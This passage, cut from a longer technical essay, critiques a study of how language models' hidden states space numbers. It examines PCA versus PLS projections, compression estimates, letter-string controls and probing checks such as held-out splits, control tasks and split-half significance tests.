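| Spearman ρ | above 0.9 in most models, 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| Fit | 31% to 60% of hidden-state variance | R² of 0.67 to 0.81 |

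The next table lists the models in order of β under PLS, with the standard deviation over runs. The PCA column shows whether each model's β was above or below the logarithmic value.

| Model | β, PCA | β, PLS | Exponent, PLS | ρ, PLS | R², PLS | Layer, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | below 1 | 1.15 ± 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | above 1 | 1.93 ± 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 6 |
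| Llama-3.1-8B | above 1 | 2.00 ± 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 4 |
| Llama-2-7B | below 1 | 2.62 ± 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | below 1 | 4.65 ± 1.32 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | about 1 | 14.87 ± 8.28 | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 7 |

β is higher under PLS in all six models, so the difference between the methods is consistent. Its size is easy to overstate, though. Four models have a PLS exponent below 0.5, which means that even the projection fitted to raw numbers compresses them more than a square root would. GPT-2 Large is almost logarithmic under PLS. AlQuabeh and colleagues describe the models with the higher PCA values as approaching linear spacing, but the highest of those values is 1.33. In that model each gap is a third larger than the one before, where linear spacing would make it ten times as large.

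Mistral-7B is the only model in which PLS shows no sign of compression. Taken literally, its β of 14.87 would mean that the gaps grow faster than the numbers do, but linear spacing is well within one standard deviation. β varied widely between runs, even though ρ (the order of the numbers) and R² (the fit) both had standard deviations of 0.00.

We would expect this instability near linear spacing. On a linear scale from 10 to 10,000, the gap from 10 to 100 takes up about 1% of the line and the gap from 100 to 1,000 about 9%. If noise moves the group around 1,000 by 4.5% of the line's length, β becomes about 6 or about 21 instead of 10, depending on the direction. β can distinguish a logarithm from a square root fairly well, but it is a poor way to confirm that a scale is linear.

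Neither the tables nor the appendix on experimental details includes held-out results for PLS, so its ρ and R² are best read as fits to the data that determined the direction. As the previous section's analysis of noise showed, PLS scores on the fitting data contain some of the target itself. That raises ρ and R², and with a raw target it also raises β. The PCA values have no such bias, so the comparison is uneven regardless of any property of the models.

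### Does PLS distort the spacing?

AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute the difference to supervision. They argue that PLS distorts the intrinsic spacing because it prioritizes covariance with the target over the original geometry, whereas PCA retains the relative spacing of the points. Their claim about PCA is weaker than their claim about PLS.

PC1 captured 31% to 60% of the variance at the reported layers. Variance is proportional to the sum of squared distances between all pairs of points, so PC1 preserved the same share of that sum. No other single direction would have preserved more, and to that extent PCA deserves its reputation for keeping the geometry. But it may not keep the distances in proportion. PC1 can flatten one stretch of a curve more than another, as it did with the five numbers on a parabola, where it turned unequal steps into equal ones.

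If the discarded variance came only from differences between numbers in the same group, or from the example numbers in the prompts, the gaps between group means on PC1 would be close to the true ones. A bend in the path through the groups would distort those gaps on PC1. The published figures don't show which happened, because they give PC1's share of the total variance but not of the variance between groups. Measuring the distances between group means in the full space would show whether the gaps are distorted.

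The claim about PLS is partly correct, because the largest numbers mostly determine the direction when the target is raw. However, PLS can only choose among directions present in the hidden states, and if those states lay on a single straight line, it would agree with PCA apart from the effect of noise. A real difference in spacing at the same layer would therefore be evidence of a second dimension related to the size of the number, not of a flaw in the projection that reveals it.

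PC1 explains only a modest share of the variance, so the rest could easily include that dimension. If PC1 explains 60% of the variance and the positions of five powers of ten along it are perfectly logarithmic, the bound from the previous section allows the correlation between the PCA and PLS scores to be as low as 0.87. In the parabola example, the spacing already differed clearly at 0.97.

Another, simpler possibility is that the two methods were applied to different hidden states. The layer with the largest PC1 share may not be the layer with the highest R², and geometry differs between layers. AlQuabeh and colleagues urge caution about the PCA table because other layers had similar variance shares. They plot the measures layer by layer for four models, but the main comparison in their tables changes both the layer and the projection. Without a comparison at one fixed layer, we can't tell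 how much of the rise in β comes from PLS.

Llama-3.1-8B had a ρ of 0.41 under PCA and 0.93 under PLS, so whether its numbers appeared in order depended on the choice of method and layer. If a projection keeps equally sized groups apart and in the right order, ρ is lowest when the numbers inside every group are reversed. With *k* groups, that minimum is about 1 − 2/*k*², which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.875 for four. A ρ of 0.41 therefore means that groups overlapped or changed places on PC1. The gaps between their means no longer represent distances on a number line, and a β computed from them doesn't measure compression.

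The same test casts some doubt on the Pythia-2.8B result under PLS. If there are four or more equal groups, its ρ of 0.78 is too low for them to be fully separate, so its β of 4.65 describes partly overlapping groups.

### Letter strings

Random letter strings have no numerical size, so they should show what the procedure returns when there is no number line to find. PLS still needs a numerical target, so AlQuabeh and colleagues treated each string as a base-26 number, with the letters as digits. This target is arbitrary for the model, except that its size depends mostly on the length of the string, because each additional letter multiplies the value by about 26.

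| Model | ρ, letters | β, letters | R², letters | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 33 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.63 | 29 |

PLS ordered the strings about as well as it ordered the numbers. In Pythia-2.8B it ordered the strings better, with a ρ of 0.90 compared with 0.78 for the numbers, and in both Llama-3 models the difference was at most 0.02. A high ρ under PLS is therefore not evidence that a model represents magnitude. If the strings came in four equally common lengths, a projection that captured only length would reach a ρ of about 0.94, higher than any value in the table.

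The β and R² columns also suggest that the positions reflect string length. Linear spacing would give a β of 26 here, because the target grows by that factor from one length to the next. Five of the six models have a β between 0.88 and 0.97, so each additional letter moved a string by nearly the same distance. Those five models have R² values from 0.44 to 0.46. For equal numbers of random strings at each length from one to four letters, positions spaced evenly by length would predict the base-26 value with an R² of about 0.45. Adding five-letter strings would lower it to 0.39.

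This matters for the control, where AlQuabeh and colleagues took the better fit for numbers as a sign that numbers naturally align along a one-dimensional path while random letters do not. Under PLS the average R² was 0.74 for numbers and 0.48 for letters. But the target for numbers is easier to predict from length than the target for letters. If the four groups of numbers sit close to 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, positions spaced evenly by digit count predict the raw value with an R² of 0.68, against 0.45 for the letters. A projection that captured only length would therefore produce most of the difference between numbers and letters.

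PC1 also captured a larger share of the variance for numbers than for letters. This is better evidence because the comparison involves no target, but it too has an ordinary explanation. Random letter strings differ in many ways unrelated to length, and those differences add variance that PC1 cannot capture.

The control is more informative about whether PLS bends the spacing towards its target than about the question it was designed to answer. The letter target grows 26-fold with each step, far more steeply than the number target. If fitting to a steep target were enough to stretch the upper end of a projection, the letter strings should show it at least as strongly as the numbers, but in five models they show no stretching. The string lengths seem to lie evenly spaced and close to a straight line in activation space, and the PLS projection preserved that spacing.

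For numbers in the same five models, β under PLS was between 1.15 and 4.65. The hidden states for numbers therefore have some property that lets a projection set the largest numbers further apart, and the hidden states for letter strings mostly lack it. Noise that leaks the target into the scores seems less likely to be the main cause, since it would have affected the letters too. The comparison is imperfect because the best layer for letters was always later than the best layer for numbers, often by 12 layers or more. Still, it is evidence that supervision alone doesn't explain the higher β.

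That additional structure could be magnitude on a scale less compressed than a logarithm, or it could come from the written form, since numbers around successive powers of ten differ in their number of digits and share many digits. Token counts alone are an unlikely source. Llama-3.1-8B splits numbers into three-digit chunks, so the token count does not rise at every power of ten. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* also reports a comparable shift in the hidden states between one-digit and two-digit numbers whether or not the tokenizer adds a token there. Digit count could still explain part of the effect under both PCA and PLS.

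### Birth years and populations

The copying task is artificial, so AlQuabeh and colleagues ran a second experiment with facts the models had to recall. They took about a thousand entities from Wikidata and asked Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries. After removing wrong and non-numerical answers, they recorded the hidden state at the question mark and fitted PLS models with one and two components. They didn't use PCA, so this experiment cannot show whether the two methods also disagree about recalled facts.

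| Model | Quantity | ρ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Birth year | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Population | 0.63 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Birth year | 0.03 | not informative |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Population | 0.62 | not informative |

The researchers interpret the β of 0.50 for birth years in Llama-3.1-8B as high compression. That value comes from PLS, so this interpretation seems to conflict with their conclusion that only PCA detects compression. They also judge β on the scale from the first experiment, where the groups were powers of ten. Here they divided the hidden states into four equally sized groups between the smallest and largest answers, which changes the β that linear spacing would produce.

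If "equally sized" means that each group covers the same number of years, linear spacing gives a β of 1. Logarithmic spacing gives almost the same value, 0.97 for four 50-year groups between 1800 and 2000, because a few centuries make little difference to the logarithm of a year. A β of 0.50 would then mean much stronger compression than a logarithm. If each group instead contains the same number of people, β depends on when those people were born. Most celebrities in a database are recent, so the groups' average years get closer together towards the present. For example, groups averaging 1800, 1900, 1950 and 1975 have gaps of 100, 50 and 25 years. An exactly linear representation of them would have a β of 0.50, so the reported value is compatible with no compression.

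The β for populations is similarly ambiguous. Groups of equal width give a linear baseline of 1, but groups with equal numbers of places could give one of 10 or more, because a few places are far larger than the rest. The measured 2.48 could therefore mean that large populations are spread out or squeezed together, depending on the grouping. AlQuabeh and colleagues consider this β unreliable for a different reason, its low ρ, and treat the smaller model's birth-year β the same way. By that standard, the PCA value for Llama-3.1-8B in the first experiment should not count either, because its ρ is 0.41.

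AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute the weaker results for populations to the quantity itself, which changes over time and which texts report inconsistently. The choice of target may matter just as much. With raw populations, a few places with hundreds of millions of inhabitants largely determine the first PLS component, and the order among towns and small countries has almost no influence on it. Extreme values may also explain the ρ of 0.03 for birth years in Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers trace it to unstructured representations of the earliest birth years, which have the most weight in the fit. Repeating the population experiment with a logarithmic target would show how much of the disorder comes from the model rather than from the choice of target.

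### The comparison still to be made

The study gives good reason to believe that the hidden state at the equals sign separates numbers of different magnitude in most of the six models, and that their spacing along the reported directions is usually far from linear. It does not establish whether PCA and PLS would give different results on the same hidden states, or whether the difference would remain if PLS had the logarithm as its target. AlQuabeh and colleagues posted the paper on 22 February 2025 and had not revised it by January 2026, so no comparison using one layer and both targets is available from them.

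Later probes with a logarithmic target, such as the ridge regression in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, test whether a weighted sum of activations can predict the logarithm. They don't show whether the first PLS component on a log target would agree with PC1, because that depends on how much variance lies along each direction.

To reconcile this study with the linear probes of Zhu and colleagues, Cacioli proposes that the encoding is logarithmic overall but close to linear over short stretches, so linear probes can succeed on it. This can't explain the difference between PCA and PLS, because both projections covered the same range of several powers of ten, over which a logarithm is far from linear. AlQuabeh and colleagues had instead cited the same probes as evidence that a linear probe fails to capture the non-linear scaling of large numbers. But those probes predicted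 logarithms, so their errors on large numbers are not evidence that the representation departs from a logarithmic scale.

Two of the original researchers have since used β without PLS. In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues projected hidden states from nine base models with PCA alone and calculated β from the projections. Models with a higher β, and so less compression, were more accurate at comparing two numbers. Models whose training text contained relatively more large integers also had a higher β.

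If β were only noise from an arbitrary projection, neither relationship would be likely. But the evidence is thin. Awad and colleagues measured integer frequency in four training corpora, so there are at most four distinct frequency values across the nine models, and they describe the link as correlational. A higher β could also accompany better number comparison for a reason other than spacing. If PC1 mixes magnitude with other features in weaker models, as it may have in Llama-3.1-8B, β would partly measure how cleanly PC1 isolates magnitude. Reporting ρ next to β for each model, and β for a second projection at the same layer, would help distinguish this effect from a difference in spacing.

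## Keeping a target-aware projection from returning its own target

The number-line study reports no held-out results for PLS, so the order and spacing of its projected numbers may come partly from the target. Researchers can measure how much with a few checks that work for both PLS and linear probes. The first is to score the projection on examples not used to fit it, because the other checks are hard to interpret without that score.

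### Separate examples for fitting and scoring

When activations outnumber examples, least squares can fit any target exactly, and a light penalty changes little. A probe trained on 26 magnitudes, with 4,096 activations for each, will reach a training R² of almost 1.0 even if the magnitudes are replaced with random values.

A least-squares probe can appear to fit a random target even when there are more examples than activations. Its expected training R² is then the number of activations divided by one less than the number of examples. Zhu and colleagues trained their probes on about 7,200 addition questions. With 4,096 activations, an unpenalised probe would explain about 57% of the variance in random targets on a training set of that size. They avoided the problem by reporting R² on questions not used for training, where a probe fitted to random targets does worse than always predicting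 the mean.

Held-out scoring also removes the bias that noise introduces into PLS. As before, let the true positions *p* lie on a line, with independent noise on every activation. A new hidden state $x_*$ with true position $p_*$ gets the score

$$x_*\cdot X^\top y = (p\cdot y)\,p_* + \text{terms that average to zero}$$

The extra term proportional to the target has disappeared because the new hidden state was not used to fit the direction. Noise still scatters the scores, but it no longer biases them towards the target. A β or ρ meant to describe the model should therefore come from held-out scores.

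A random split of the prompts is not enough if the same number appears in several of them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained a linear probe to predict it from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. The probe was right 71.2% of the time on new sentences, although the tags had no pattern to learn. It had memorised the tags of individual words, and most of those words appeared again in the new sentences.

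A probe can memorise numbers in the same way, so all prompts containing a given number should go on the same side of the split. Zhu's group split by question instead. There are only 90 two-digit numbers, so nearly every one in their test set also appeared in training, but repeats would have been rare for numbers of five or more digits. Probably under a fifth of the test questions had a first number that was also a first number in training, so memorisation can explain only a small part of their result.

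Choosing a layer is also a form of fitting. If a researcher scores 33 layers on the held-out data and reports the best one, the reported score will tend to be too high because the same data was used to choose the layer. Yuchi, Du and Eisner avoid this in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* by choosing the layer on a validation set and reporting results from a third set.

### Holding out whole ranges

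A random split by value may put 4,711 in the test set and 4,710 and 4,712 in the training set. This tests whether a probe can fill small gaps, but it doesn't distinguish a direction for magnitude from a collection of features for separate ranges.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from their names. They explain that a model might have a separate feature for each country and no representation of space. A probe could still place every city near the centre of its country by giving each country's feature the right weight, and the map would then come from the probe's training targets. Likewise, if a model had one feature for three-digit numbers, another for four-digit numbers and so on, a probe could arrange the groups in any order and with any spacing.

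Leaving a whole range of numbers out of the training data shows whether the model has a direction for magnitude or only a separate feature for each digit length. If it has only separate features, a ridge probe trained without four-digit numbers leaves the weight on the four-digit feature at zero, and four-digit numbers would then land at an arbitrary place. If the model has a direction for magnitude, they should land between the three-digit and five-digit numbers.

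Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country, century or decade at a time. For each item, they measured the share of items whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random predictions give 0.5. The results for the largest model, Llama-2-70B, were as follows.

| Data | Held-out block | Error, random split | Error, block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
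| Release dates of songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Places in the world | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in New York City | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |

The probes still predicted dates well, which makes separate century features an unlikely explanation for the results on historical figures. They did worse on places, putting held-out countries in roughly the right direction relative to the others but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the probes extract features the model has learned but memorise the conversion to human coordinates. They also note that a hierarchy of features that cut across countries and decades could produce the same results.

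The held-out block has to be contiguous in value. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) illustrates this in a different setting, training a language model on binary addition and multiplication. Accuracy fell by 4 to 6 percentage points when the held-out problems were close together in value, but changed very little when they were close together in their written digits.

Holding out a block at the end of the range is a harder test, because the probe has to extrapolate. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained probes on word vectors for 80% of the integers from −500 to 500. The probes predicted the remaining 20% accurately but failed on larger numbers.

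Testing a probe outside its training range can reveal spacing that a good fit within the range hides. If hidden states lay on a single line with perfectly logarithmic spacing, a probe trained on the raw values of numbers spread evenly from 100 to 1,000 would have an R² of 0.93 in that range, which might pass for linear spacing. But it would predict about 1,850 for 10,000, while a probe on linearly spaced states would predict 10,000. In a real model, poor extrapolation is harder to interpret because longer numbers may also differ in ways absent from the training range. The test is most informative when the predictions bend smoothly away from the true values instead of jumping when the numbers gain a digit.

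### Changing the scale of the target

The next check is to refit the projection with the raw value, its logarithm and its rank as targets. Researchers often choose a scale for statistical convenience. In *How High Is 0.6?*, for instance, Garg (2026) probed the logarithm of a quantity because this reduced its skew from 3.9 to −0.6. Such a choice is reasonable, but it isn't a claim about how the model spaces the quantity.

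The two main probing studies of written numbers both used base-2 logarithms. The second and third columns below describe experiments by Yuchi and colleagues.

| | Addition questions (Zhu's group) | Mixed notation | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 2 to 10 digits | 2 to 9 digits, one of each pair in scientific notation | numerals as they occur in the text |
| Data | 9,000 questions, 80% for training | 11,200 pairs, 8,000 for training | 5,000 numerals, 4,000 for training |
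| Probe | ridge, penalty 0.1 | ridge, penalty 1 | ridge, penalty 1 |
| Target | log₂ of the number | log₂ of the number | log₂ of the number |
| Held-out R² | high at every layer | above 0.998 (Mistral-7B) | 0.51 (Mistral-7B) |
| Precision | fewer than half within 1% | median error about 2.3% | median error about 19% |

The results agree where they overlap. Yuchi and colleagues describe the earlier finding as linear encoding "in log-space". Neither study compares its probes with probes trained on raw values, so neither shows which scale fits better.

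Yuchi and colleagues varied the notation. A Mistral-7B probe trained only on ordinary decimals reached an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals. Training on both gave an R² above 0.998. A single direction can therefore work for both notations, but training on only one doesn't recover it, presumably because features specific to that notation predict the target just as well. It is useful to hold out a notation as well as a range of values.

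Comparing R² for a raw target with R² for a logarithmic one takes some care, because the two scales weight errors differently. A 7% error on 1,000 is an error of 70, and a 7% error on 1,000,000 is an error of 70,000. These errors count equally on the logarithmic scale, but on the raw scale the second adds a million times as much to the sum of squared errors. Large numbers also dominate the total variance of the raw values. If a data set contains equally many numbers of each length from 2 to 10 digits, spread evenly within each length, the ten-digit numbers account for 90% of that variance.

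Two deliberately poor predictors show the consequences for such a data set. One uses only the number of digits in a number. The other predicts every ten-digit number exactly but gives the same prediction for everything from 10 to 999,999,999. Each makes the best predictions possible with the information it has.

| Predictor | R², raw value | R², logarithm | R², rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of digits only | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
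| Ten-digit numbers only | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Either predictor can reach an R² of 0.99 on a suitable scale. On the logarithmic scale, this data set has a standard deviation of about 8.6 doublings, so an R² of 0.99 leaves a typical error of 0.86 doublings, or a factor of 1.8. In Zhu's results, for example, R² was already high at the first layer of Llama-2-7B, where the predictions formed horizontal bands, one for each number length. The predictions followed the individual values closely only in the middle layers.

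Rank depends on how the researcher sampled the numbers, so it isn't a neutral choice even though it makes no assumption about gaps. With equally many numbers of each length, rank is nearly proportional to the logarithm, which is why the last two columns agree. If the sample were every integer from 1 to 1,000, rank would equal the raw value.

It makes no sense, then, to compare an R² of 0.95 on logarithms with an R² of 0.80 on raw values. Both sets of predictions have to be on one scale first. Yuchi and colleagues convert the error of a logarithmic probe into a relative error with

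$$\text{relative error} = 2^{\,\text{median}\,|\hat y-\log_2 x|}-1$$

where *x* is the true number and *ŷ* the predicted logarithm. This measure gives small and large numbers equal weight, but as a median it ignores the worst predictions. On scientific papers, a median error of 19% accompanies an R² of only 0.51. If the errors followed a bell curve, those two figures would require most of the numbers in the papers to lie within a factor of about two of one another, which is hardly plausible. More likely, the probe is close for many numerals and far off for a minority.

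A raw-value probe's predictions are harder to convert to logarithms, because some may be negative. Converting a logarithmic probe's predictions to raw values also puts that probe at a disadvantage. If its errors are symmetric on the logarithmic scale, undoing the logarithm gives an estimate of the median, but the mean minimises squared error on the raw scale. With a typical error of one doubling and a bell-shaped error distribution, the mean is 27% higher than the median.

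A fairer method treats each probe's output as a score and uses a separate set of held-out examples to fit a monotone curve from scores to numbers. The researcher can then compare the converted predictions on the remaining held-out numbers, on both scales. This tests which direction contains more information about the number, without penalising a probe for the units of its training target. The shape of each curve shows the spacing along that probe's direction.

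A high held-out R² shows only that the hidden states contain a direction with roughly the target's spacing. It does not establish how the model spaces the numbers, because hidden states on a curve can contain both a nearly logarithmic direction and a nearly linear one. A poor fit can be more informative. If a probe with ample data predicts held-out logarithms well but raw values poorly, even after accounting for the weight of the largest numbers, the model probably has no direction along which the numbers are spaced linearly.

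Gurnee and Tegmark found a sign that probes contribute some of the scale themselves. They restricted their probes to the first few principal components, then gradually added more. The Spearman correlation rose much faster than R², so the leading components contained much of the order, but recovering actual dates and coordinates took many more components. They suggest that the extra weights convert the model's coordinates into human ones. Anyone studying the model's own spacing would want to see it before that conversion.

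### Shuffled targets and control tasks

A held-out score still needs a baseline. The simplest way to get one is to shuffle the targets among the examples and repeat the whole procedure. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which tests geographic knowledge, does this ten times and reports how far the real probe's error falls below the average error on shuffled targets, as a proportion of that average. This measure can overstate a probe's performance when the probes trained on shuffled targets overfit badly. If the real probe's squared error is 0.6 times the variance of the target and the shuffled probe's is 1.5 times the variance, the reduction is 60%, while R² is only 0.4. Reporting both the reduction and R² is therefore safer.

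Hewitt and Liang's random tags, which they call a control task, are a more demanding baseline when the same items recur. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. Their linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

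The equivalent control for numbers assigns each number a random target and uses that target in every prompt containing the number. It measures memorisation when the same numbers appear in both the training and test sets. If the data are split by value, no test number appears in training, so the probe should fail to predict the random targets, and an ordinary shuffle of the targets is enough.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks. Hewitt and Liang attribute success on random labels to the probe alone, since no representation could contain such labels. A method that probes a model by prompting it scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, contrary to the paper's other evidence. But random tags depend on word identity, which may be easier to read from some representations than from others. Control accuracy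 therefore reflects the representation as well as the probe, and low selectivity alone doesn't discredit a result.

A complete shuffle also breaks the link between the target and everything that predicts it, including trivial cues, so a probe that does better than this control may still be reading only the length of the number. Zhu's group used a better control, training probes to predict a random number with the same number of digits as the one in the question. A probe that read only length would do equally well on both targets. Errors were consistently lower for the real numbers, so the hidden states contain information about magnitude beyond length.

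Shuffling labels within groups applies the same idea to other cues. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into a model recovers the answer. States from early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat this control. For numbers, the corresponding control would shuffle values only among numbers with the same number of digits.

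Garg turns this comparison into a scale. The floor is the best R² obtainable from a stated set of simple inputs, the ceiling is the best obtainable from the full input, and a probe's score is the share of the gap that it covers:

$$U=\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

If the numbers in the mixed-notation experiment are spread evenly within each length, knowing only the order of magnitude gives an R² of about 0.988 on the logarithm. The probe's R² of 0.998 is only 0.01 above that floor, but the difference covers about 84% of the gap between the floor and a ceiling of 1, which is most of the variation within each order of magnitude.

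The answer depends heavily on what counts as a simple input. Garg computed floors for data sets of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, which other researchers had used to study whether models represent truth. A classifier using only short sequences of characters and words was right 97% to 99% of the time, leaving little for a probe of the hidden states to add. Because the digits of a written number determine its value, a sufficiently detailed description of the text would raise the floor to a perfect score. A floor for written numbers is therefore useful only when it represents a specific alternative, such as digit count. A floor based on the text is a more general test when the model must recall a fact that the prompt does not contain, such as a birth year.

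### Significance tests for PLS components

Repeated splits give a distribution of held-out scores, but turning it into a significance test is not straightforward because the splits overlap. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki propose a split-half test for this purpose:

1. Divide the examples at random into two halves.
2. Fit one PLS component to the first half, predict the target in the second, and record the correlation *r* between predictions and true values.
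3. Transform the correlation to *z* = arctanh(*r*), which makes its distribution closer to a bell curve.
4. Repeat with *J* random splits and compute

$$t=\frac{\bar z}{S\sqrt{\frac1J+\frac{n_2}{n_1}}}$$

where $\bar z$ and *S* are the mean and standard deviation of the *z* values, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the fitting and scoring halves. An ordinary *t*-test would have only 1/*J* under the root, as if each split were a new experiment. The second term, a correction due to Nadeau and Bengio, allows for the overlap. With 50 splits into equal halves it makes the standard error about seven times as large. Without the correction, the test rejected a true null hypothesis 30% of the time on the Tecator spectra.

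Lenartowicz and Plisiecki recommend this version only with at least 25 examples and a stable rank of at least 3. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along PC1, after scaling every column to equal variance, so a value of 3 means PC1 holds a third of the variance. They checked the rule on 25 designs in which the target had no relation to the predictors, with 5,000 simulated data sets for each. The rule flagged every design whose error rate differed meaningfully from the nominal 5% or 10%, though some designs that passed were conservative.

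Hidden states of numbers may often fail to meet this condition. In the number-line study, PC1 explained 31% to 60% of the variance at the reported PCA layers, which implies a stable rank of about 3.2 down to 1.7. These figures are only a rough guide because they cover one layer per model and probably use unscaled activations.

When the data fail the rule, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki recommend a permutation test. The researcher keeps the same splits, shuffles the target many times, and recomputes the average *z* after each shuffle. If *b* of the *B* shuffles give an average at least as high as the real one, the *p*-value is (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1). Because the one-component PLS direction is linear in the target, the calculation reduces to matrix products and needs no refitting. With 200 examples and 20,000 predictors, the permutation test took 1.15 times as long as the *t*-test.

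The permutation test assumes that the examples are independent. Ten prompts containing the same number are not, and shuffling their targets separately can give them different targets, which can make the real result look more unusual than it is. Averaging the hidden states for each number before the test, or using one prompt per number, avoids the problem. If the procedure includes choosing a layer, the researcher has to repeat that choice after every shuffle.

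To test several components, the researcher takes them in the order PLS extracts them and stops at the first one that fails. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki prove that, with a single split and deflation based only on the training half, this limits the chance of keeping any component that adds only noise. For repeated splits, they have simulations with up to three deflations but no proof. If deflation used all the data, the permutation test is exact only for the first component. Rotating the components afterwards to make them easier to interpret doesn't change their joint predictions, but the individual rotated axes have no significance tests of their own.

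Their main example with real text data predicts valence, the pleasantness of a word's meaning, from 300-dimensional word vectors. The cross-validated R² barely rose after the second component, with successive values of 0.601, 0.619 and 0.625, so someone choosing a simple model would stop at two. Yet the repeated-split test gave a *p*-value of about 10⁻²⁴ for the third component and 10⁻¹¹ for the fourth, and the single-split version kept all five components tested. With more than 13,000 rated words, the tests can detect even a tiny improvement, whereas R² measures its size. Neither result means that the vectors contain five kinds of pleasantness.

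Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's evidence comes from word vectors and infrared spectra. They did not test linear probes on the hidden states of deep networks. The permutation test kept its error rate at the 5% and 10% levels when they applied it to a ridge probe, while the corrected *t*-test lost power outside PLS, so the permutation test is the better choice for that kind of probe.

A significant result shows that the projection predicts the target better than chance, but not what the axis represents. A correlation as strong as the one for random letter strings in the number-line study would be significant on a few dozen held-out examples, though it probably came from string length. The tests also can't show how values are spaced along the axis, because they use only the correlation between predictions and target. Perfectly logarithmic positions for the powers of ten from 10 to 100,000 still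 correlate at 0.76 with the raw values, so with enough examples they would pass whether the target was the raw values or their logarithms.

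## When PCA misses structure or produces a misleading shape

PCA doesn't use a target, so no target information can leak into its scores and it doesn't need the checks that PLS does. It still isn't neutral, because its direction follows the variance of the hidden states, and much of that variance depends on which numbers a researcher uses, how often each appears, how the activations are scaled and what else changes between prompts.

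### Sampling, scaling and the rest of the prompt

Sampling alone can change the direction of PC1. In the parabola example at γ = 0.5, PC1 was the logarithmic axis, and it remains so if a researcher samples many numbers from 10 to 100,000 evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the researcher instead uses every whole number in that range once, nine tenths of them lie above 10,000. Most of the variance then comes from one steep stretch of the curve, and PC1 turns 51° away from the logarithmic axis. The four gaps between successive powers of ten along PC1 become −0.85, 0.38, 1.62 and 2.85.

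Those gaps are almost the same as the ones least squares produced with the raw value as its target. PCA never used the raw value, but sampling the numbers evenly on the raw scale had much the same effect. The usual summaries would not reveal the problem either. PC1 now holds 97% of the variance, and its Spearman correlation with the number is close to 1 because only the numbers below about 150 are in reverse order. AlQuabeh and colleagues sampled around successive powers of ten, which is close to sampling evenly on a logarithmic scale, so their sampling could explain some of the logarithm-like spacing they found.

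A few unusual prompts can also change the directions PCA finds. Li, Li and Yao (2026) point out in *Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean* that a small fraction of samples from a shifted distribution can greatly change the leading components. Displacing a fraction *f* of the hidden states by a distance *m* adds *f*(1 − *f*)*m*² to the variance in that direction. When 5% of the prompts have a different format, a displacement of 4.6 times the standard deviation of the magnitude scores adds as much variance as those scores have. Any larger displacement makes PC1 align with the format difference instead of magnitude.

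Scaling matters for the same reason, as in the five-number example. On unscaled hidden states, PC1 may mostly reflect one activation that happens to have large values. But dividing every activation by its standard deviation amplifies activations that barely respond to anything.

PC1 can miss a quantity if something else in the data varies more. *Noninvasive Temperature Measurements in Tissue-Simulating Phantoms Using a Solid-State Near-Infrared Sensor* (2024) contains an example from spectroscopy, with 700 spectra of seven tissue-like materials at five temperatures. PC1 scores hardly changed with temperature, but scores on each of the next four components correlated with it. Differences between the materials probably dominated PC1. In a number study, the sentence template or the other numbers in the prompt could dominate PC1 instead, which may be why ρ was only 0.41 under PCA for Llama-3.1-8B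 in the number-line study.

### Birth years, populations and elevations

Heinzerling and Inui compared PCA and PLS on six properties that a model has to recall: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they sampled 1,000 popular entities from Wikidata and asked Llama-2-13B a question such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?" They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the entity's name, about 30% of the way through the layers. The target was the model's own answer, whether or not it was correct.

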